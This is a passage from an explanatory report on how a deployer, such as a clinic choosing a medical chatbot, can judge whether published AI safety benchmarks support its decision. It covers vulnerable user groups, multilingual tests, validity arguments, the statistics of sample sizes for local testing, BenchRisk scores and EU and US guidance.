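The expected-harm formula still holds if severity means the average harm of the failures that actually occur. But that average is 4.2 for Model E and 1.9 for Model F, so a panel of stakeholders couldn't supply it without knowing which users each model fails. Severity per failure also seemed to differ between models on the teenage mental-health benchmark.

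The solution is to treat each group's requests as a category of their own, just as a deployer might split advice into health and tax. If $g$ stands for the group, then

$$H = N \sum_k \sum_g e_{kg}\, f_{kg}\, s_{kg}$$

where $e_{kg}$ is the share of all requests that are in category $k$ and come from group $g$. This requires a failure rate for each group, which a benchmark can't provide if its prompts reveal nothing about the user and its judge assumes an average one.

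The covariance can also be negative. If a model takes more care with vulnerable users than with others, multiplying the averages overstates the harm.

### Tests for children and people in crisis

Some benchmarks now take into account who the user is. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduced a test for responses that are safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. Other benchmarks focus on a single group.

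Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested how 13 models answer children aged 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions based on situations that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online, and asked each one in three ways. The first version gave no sign that a child was asking. The second contained a hint, such as a mention of a school friend. The third gave the child's age range in the model's standing instructions. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on criteria such as harmful content, suitable language and sensible boundaries.

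Every model scored highest when given the user's age range. On average, hinting at the user's age raised the score by 0.89 points, and stating the age range raised it by 1.67. Not all of this improvement is a gain in safety in the ordinary sense. When nothing suggested that the user was a child, the judge found 88% of the answers unsuited to a child's stage of development, but writing for adults is reasonable in that case. The distinction matters less for a children's service, where an explanation of sex written for adults is a failure whatever the reason.

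Knowing a user's age isn't always enough to judge whether an answer is safe. Telling a worried child to talk to a parent is usually good advice, but it can be dangerous if the parent is the problem. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 responses to questions where a parent or relative might be causing harm. About a quarter recommended a parent or family member without qualification, and fewer than a third explicitly suggested an adult who wasn't involved.

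Tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis have done more to check the automated judge. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) simulated users with different levels of suicide risk and different ways of disclosing it. Licensed clinicians independently rated the chatbots' behaviour, and the results supported the reliability of the automated judge. *K-Bench* (2026) also combines varied patients with scoring calibrated by clinicians. It found that weaker models persistently failed to explore a patient's risk. Kempermann and colleagues' ratings would be much more convincing if doctors and financial advisers checked them in a similar way.

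### Tests across languages and cultures

A model may also treat the same question differently depending on the user's language. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 prompts on topics such as caste, religion and false health claims, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models responded, and GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. A model's responses got the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time.

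The inconsistency is smaller than this suggests, because a single differing label among the 12 languages counts as disagreement. If a model's response got its usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others, all 12 would match only about 13% of the time. Some of the apparent inconsistency also probably comes from errors by the judge, whose agreement with bilingual human raters was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

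There is better evidence that the effect of language depends on the model. When Arif and colleagues translated their questions for children into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, models overall scored significantly lower in Urdu than in the other languages. Several small models did especially badly in Urdu, but some of the stronger ones did at least as well as in English. A company that serves Urdu speakers therefore can't estimate a model's Urdu score by subtracting a standard amount from its English score.

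Culture can matter even when the language stays the same. Arif and colleagues also asked their questions in English, told the models that the child lived in China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan, and scored how well the answers fitted local customs. Every model scored highest for Nigeria, and most scored lowest for India or Pakistan. The judge used different rules for each country, so some of the difference may be because some rules were stricter.

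### The cost of taking users into account

Each added user profile means rating every answer again. Kempermann and colleagues used nine profiles per topic, so the 144 answers in the first study yield 1,296 combinations of answer and profile. With nine profiles, AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would require 108,000 ratings for every system tested. If the model also sees the profile, it has to write a new answer for each one.

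A deployer can reduce the testing needed by concentrating on the users likely to suffer the most harm. In the example with two groups, the vulnerable tenth of users suffer 85% of the expected harm. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include only about 100 of theirs, and the estimate of their 10% failure rate could easily be wrong by six points in either direction. To estimate total harm as precisely as possible, the deployer should run about 70% of its tests on this group, then weight each group's results by its true share of users. Kempermann and colleagues similarly recommend prioritizing highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations.

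A model that adapts to its users must also find out about them. Wu, Sun and colleagues (*Personalized Safety in LLMs*, 2025) built a test with 14,000 scenarios and ran it on six models. When the models had a full profile of the user, their average rating rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. One of the three qualities rated was how well an answer suited the user, so part of the gain may be in relevance rather than safety.

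The researchers then built a system called RAISE that asks users for the facts it needs. It works out in advance which facts are most useful for each kind of question, and stops asking when it has enough to answer. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised ratings by up to 31.6%, compared with 43% for a full profile. A few questions are a minor inconvenience when someone is deciding whether to change careers, but a bigger problem in an emergency or if the user finds them intrusive and gives up.

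The alternative is to remember what users have said before, but many people would not want a company to keep their health records and private troubles. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire after a time or remain under the user's control. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) also warns that memory can cause new failures, because a harmful request can look legitimate to a model that reads it alongside the user's history. A deployer that adds memory to protect vulnerable users would therefore have to repeat its ordinary safety tests with memory on.

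Some services can avoid most of these drawbacks because the relevant fact is the same for all their users. A homework helper for young children can state the children's age range in its standing instructions, as in Arif and colleagues' third version, without collecting personal data. A clinic's patients have different illnesses, so its chatbot would have to ask patients about their illnesses or read their records, and the clinic would need their consent for that.

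## What evidence would justify relying on a benchmark for a particular deployment?

The same benchmark score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. Educational testing has faced this problem for decades, because schools and employers use exam results for decisions the examiners never had in mind. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity depends on how people interpret and use a score, not on the test alone. Michael Kane turned this idea into a practical method called the validity argument. Anyone who wants to use a score states the claim it should support, lists the assumptions needed to get from the score to the claim, and looks for evidence on each one.

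Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this approach to AI. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. For example, an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad can probably answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but it may still lack human-level reasoning.

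In the clinic's comparison, Model A failed on 2% of the benchmark's medical-advice prompts and Model B failed on 6%. The table lists several claims the clinic could make from these results. Each claim requires its own assumptions and those in the rows above it.

| Claim | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| A fails less often than B on prompts like the benchmark's | The judge is about as accurate for A as for B, and the gap is too large to be chance |
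| A will fail less often than B with the clinic's patients | Patients' messages and the clinic's software don't reverse the order |
| A will fail on less than 3% of patients' medical questions | The failure rate carries over, as well as the order |
| A is safe enough for the clinic | The clinic has tested for every serious harm, and the people affected accept the remaining risk |

Messick treated all validity evidence as evidence about whether a test measures the right concept. Salaudeen and colleagues side with later critics, who think prediction is enough for some purposes. On that view, the clinic can use a benchmark to choose between A and B without defining "safety", provided models with lower failure rates on the benchmark also fail less often with patients. It needs to define safety only if it wants to claim that A is safe.

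Benchmark makers often don't provide this evidence, so the people who use their scores have to find it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Most papers defined what they were testing, but almost half of the definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

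Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning, and only 8.1% concern alignment, so the figures may be different for safety tests. But Bean and colleagues describe a problem that applies directly to the clinic. Some benchmarks reuse questions from calculator-free mathematics exams, which use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the results don't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Medical exam questions have a similar flaw because the examiner has already picked out the relevant symptoms, whereas a patient may leave out the most important one.

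### Setting the standard before seeing the scores

The clinic's first step is to write down what the chatbot will do and how each task could harm someone. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does this for a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice. In a summary, the chatbot might leave out a condition or invent one. In triage, it might suggest the wrong treatment or systematically recommend less care for some groups of patients.

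Some harms don't come from the text of a response. If the clinic is most worried that an urgent message will never reach a nurse, a score for chatbot responses can't measure that risk, and the clinic should test its message system instead.

The clinic then sets its floors and weights. IMDA recommends setting thresholds before testing so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results, though it allows later changes with a good justification, such as a new safeguard. For severe or irreversible harms, it recommends floors, which it calls "hard-gates". For example, a model would pass a benchmark's self-harm prompts only if it failed none of them.

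When no absolute limit is obvious, IMDA suggests comparing the product with human staff, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version. The clinic's best comparison is probably with the nurses who answer its telephone line, since a model could match other chatbots and still be unsafe. If patients and staff can't say what failure rate they would accept, benchmark scores may still help the clinic rank the models, but not determine whether any of them is good enough.

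### Checking the benchmark against the clinic's list

Next, the clinic looks for a benchmark category that matches each harm on its list, though a category with the right name may still test something else.

| Harm at the clinic | Closest published test | Can the clinic rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | AILuminate, specialized advice | No, because a disclaimer is enough to pass |
| Missed emergency | NOHARM, severe omissions | Only partly, because it tests advice to doctors |
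| Encouraging self-harm | AILuminate, suicide and self-harm | Perhaps, if clinicians agree with the judge |
| Leaking a patient's records | AILuminate, privacy | No, because the test has no access to the clinic's records |
| Refusing a legitimate question | None in AILuminate | No |

IMDA's kit likewise recommends no public benchmark for leaks in general, because what an application can reveal depends on the data it can reach. If a heavily weighted harm has no good match in the benchmark, the clinic can't rely on the overall score, though it may still be able to use the results for individual categories.

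The clinic also has to check the judge. A few clinicians should read the rubric, then label a sample of both models' responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. They need to find out whether the judge makes the same errors for both models, since reweighting the harms can't correct an error that affects only one model. If the clinicians' labels reverse the order of the models, the clinic should discard the score.

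Different judges can score the same benchmark. IMDA recommends AILuminate for harmful content in a Western context and offers it through a free toolkit, Moonshot. Moonshot uses LlamaGuard-2-8B as the judge, while MLCommons uses its own undisclosed combination of models. A clinic that runs the test in Moonshot therefore can't assume that its failure rates are comparable to those behind the official grades.

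Finally, someone should compare the benchmark's prompts with real messages from a pilot or the telephone line. If patients typically explain their problem over ten messages, or write in a language the benchmark doesn't include, the clinic shouldn't use the benchmark's failure rates to estimate its own. The benchmark's ranking of the models might still hold, but the clinic would need local tests to find out.

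### How many local tests are enough?

The clinic should run these tests on the finished product, with its instructions, filters and documents in place. The number of tests depends on how low a failure rate it wants to establish. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

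Running 300 tests without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If a few tests fail, the claim can still be supported, but it takes more tests.

| Failures | Tests needed to support "below 1%" | Tests needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

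The clinic should choose a row before it starts testing. If it runs 300 tests, sees a failure and then reports only a second set of 300 with no failures, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A chatbot can also meet the limit and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 test cases without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A clinic that wants to avoid rejecting good chatbots should plan a larger test that allows a few failures.

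IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These are enough to reveal common problems, but 50 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 6%, which is weak evidence for a strict pass/fail requirement on self-harm. IMDA also says roughly 10,000 prompts are needed to detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but the correct number is about 92,000. At that failure rate, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing a failure.

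The formula assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the clinic writes ten questions and rewords each one 30 times. If the chatbot handles every version of a question the same way, the 300 prompts count as only ten independent tests, and even if none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26%.

A more important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. The upper bound applies only to the kind of requests in the test, so the best source is a random sample of patients' messages. Staff who invent cases may write clear, complete questions that are easier to answer than real ones. If they write hard cases instead, the measured failure rate will probably be too high, which is a safer mistake. A random sample will contain few emergencies, however, so the clinic needs a separate set of 300 cases for each category in which it wants to claim a failure rate below 1%.

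Someone also has to judge the responses. If a nurse takes two minutes per response, 300 responses take ten hours and 3,000 take 100 hours. An automatic judge is faster, but the clinic has to allow for the failures that the judge misses. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, 300 tests with nothing flagged support a claim that the failure rate is below 1.25%, rather than below 1%.

Comparing two models takes fewer tests than showing that one of them hardly ever fails. If A and B fail locally at the same rates as on the benchmark, 300 medical tests of each will produce about six failures for A and 18 for B. The 95% interval for the difference in failure rates is then roughly one to seven percentage points, enough to conclude that A is better. The upper bound on A's failure rate would be about 4%, so A would also meet the patients' limit of 5%. If the models rank differently in the local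 tests than on the benchmark, the clinic should rely on the local tests.

### Varying the weights, deciding and monitoring

The clinic now recalculates both scores for every set of weights that its patients and staff can defend. It should vary the failure rates too. On the benchmark's rates, A is safer than B if medical advice has a weight above about 0.64. But six failures in 300 tests are compatible with a true rate of 3.5% for A, and at that rate the weight would have to be above 0.74. If the stakeholders' weights range from 0.7 to 0.9, the clinic can't be sure that A is safer under all of them, so it needs more tests or another reason to prefer one model.

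If A meets every floor and stays ahead, the clinic can choose it and rely on the score as part of the reason. It should reject A if A misses any floor. The clinic should record which model version, instructions, filters and documents it tested, and test again if any of them changes. If it hasn't been able to test for a serious harm, it needs another safeguard, such as a nurse who checks every response about an overdose, or it should not use the chatbot for that task.

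Monitoring can provide stronger evidence than any test before launch. If staff check 100 randomly chosen conversations a week, they will have checked 300 after three weeks and 3,000 after 30. Suppose the clinic accepted a failure rate of 1%. At that rate, staff should find about three failures in the first 300 conversations, and would find eight or more only about 1% of the time. If they do find eight or more, the clinic should stop relying on its earlier results and consider suspending the chatbot.

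Patients' questions also change. One benchmark developer cites the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. A test written before these drugs became popular may contain no questions about them.

### What deployers and benchmark developers do

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks, four working in industry at the time and one in academia. They said published benchmarks were useful in principle for measuring progress and comparing models, but that they did not use them in their own safety evaluations. The industry developers relied on attempts to break their systems and on users' logs and feedback, and kept changing their tests in response. Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to, partly because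 they had little money or incentive and did not know whether anyone was using their work.

Five people recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts can't represent the whole field. Internal tests are not necessarily better than published ones, since companies rarely let outsiders examine them. Still, people who know a benchmark's weaknesses well are worth listening to when they choose other evidence for their own decisions.

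A larger exercise in Singapore supports the same conclusion. In early 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which also helped build AILuminate, paired 17 organisations that deploy AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and the testers had to examine the whole application, not just its model. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark data, except to check content safety in products for the public.

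Two health applications show the difference. The makers of HealthHub AI, a health assistant for the public, worried about content that could harm users' wellbeing, and their testers used general content-safety benchmarks. Changi General Hospital worried mainly that its tool for summarising medical reports would extract a wrong fact or recommend the wrong follow-up for a particular patient. No general benchmark covers that, so the testers used the hospital's own historical data.

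The pilot is good evidence of what deployers choose to test, but not of whether they chose well. Firms that sell custom tests have a reason to recommend them, and the organisers did not ask for access to the test results, so they couldn't compare each product's local failure rate with its model's benchmark score. Such comparisons across many products would be the most direct evidence that a benchmark predicts safety in use, but a single clinic with two models can't collect that many.

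The project may still provide one. It became a permanent programme on 7 July 2025, and participants publish a case study or report after up to three months of testing, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Taking part does not mean that a product has regulatory approval.

### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

A clinic choosing among several benchmarks could start with BenchRisk, which scores how well a benchmark guards against misleading its users. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) lists 57 ways a benchmark could lead someone to a wrong or unsupported conclusion, and 196 measures that reduce the risk. Experts rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 1. Each problem's likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and a benchmark earns points for measures that reduce either number.

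For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it. This problem has a severity of 0.8. MLCommons restricts such runs, which the experts think reduces the likelihood by 70%, so AILuminate earns

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.8 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.56$$

points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five areas and converts the totals to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the benchmark's makers have dealt with every known risk. The table compares AILuminate, which had the highest average of the 26 benchmarks, with AIR-BENCH, whose prompts are public.

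| Area | Question for the user | AILuminate | AIR-BENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Will the results stay reliable over time? | 75 | 4 |
| Correctness | Are the results free of bias? | 77 | 33 |
| Comprehensiveness | Does the test cover what it is meant to cover? | 51 | 43 |
| Consistency | Would a repeat give similar results? | 81 | 43 |
| Intelligibility | Will users understand the results? | 86 | 45 |
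| Average | | 74 | 34 |

AILuminate's low score for comprehensiveness matters most to the clinic. That score is hard to see in the BenchRisk average, which weights five areas equally, as AILuminate does with its hazard categories. The clinic should look at the separate scores and weigh them by its own priorities. For instance, a longevity score near zero is a reason to distrust good results from a new model whose developer could have trained it on the prompts.

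BenchRisk scores also depend on judgment. BenchRisk shares at least one author with AILuminate, and five reviewers who independently scored another benchmark agreed only moderately. The reviewers rely on what benchmark makers report about their own practices, so a high score means that the makers have reported sensible precautions. The clinic can't learn from the score whether its patients' messages resemble the benchmark's prompts.

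### What the law and official guidance ask for

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system to test it before putting it on the market, using metrics and thresholds that were defined in advance and suit the system's intended purpose. A general safety score is unlikely to be enough on its own. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, so a clinic that builds its own chatbot could count. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it does. The Act's list includes software that triages emergency patients, but not a chatbot that only gives a clinic's opening hours.

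These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to allow time to finish technical standards, and until those are ready companies lack some details of how to comply.

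The Act relies on benchmarks more directly for general-purpose models, where they help to decide which models pose systemic risks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks and warned against placing disproportionate trust in benchmarks. They deliberately collected criticism, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

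The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to running and reporting benchmark tests. A companion document, AI 800-3, explains how to estimate a model's accuracy on questions beyond those in a benchmark. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method helps support the first claim in the clinic's validity argument, that A does better than B on prompts like the benchmark's, but it doesn't establish that patients will send prompts like those. NIST's ARIA programme comes closer to addressing that question, since it assesses AI systems under varied real-world conditions, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

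Much official guidance doesn't explain what a result means for a deployer. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for evaluations in July 2026 but excluded the interpretation of results. IMDA's kit is more helpful. It recommends that each organisation set its own baseline instead of using a universal one, because a medical diagnosis tool needs greater accuracy than a general enquiry service. It also describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which by default passes a chatbot if 95% of its responses are safe. A chatbot tested on all 1,600 of the service's prompts could therefore pass with 80 unsafe responses. But a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires an investigation, whatever the overall score.
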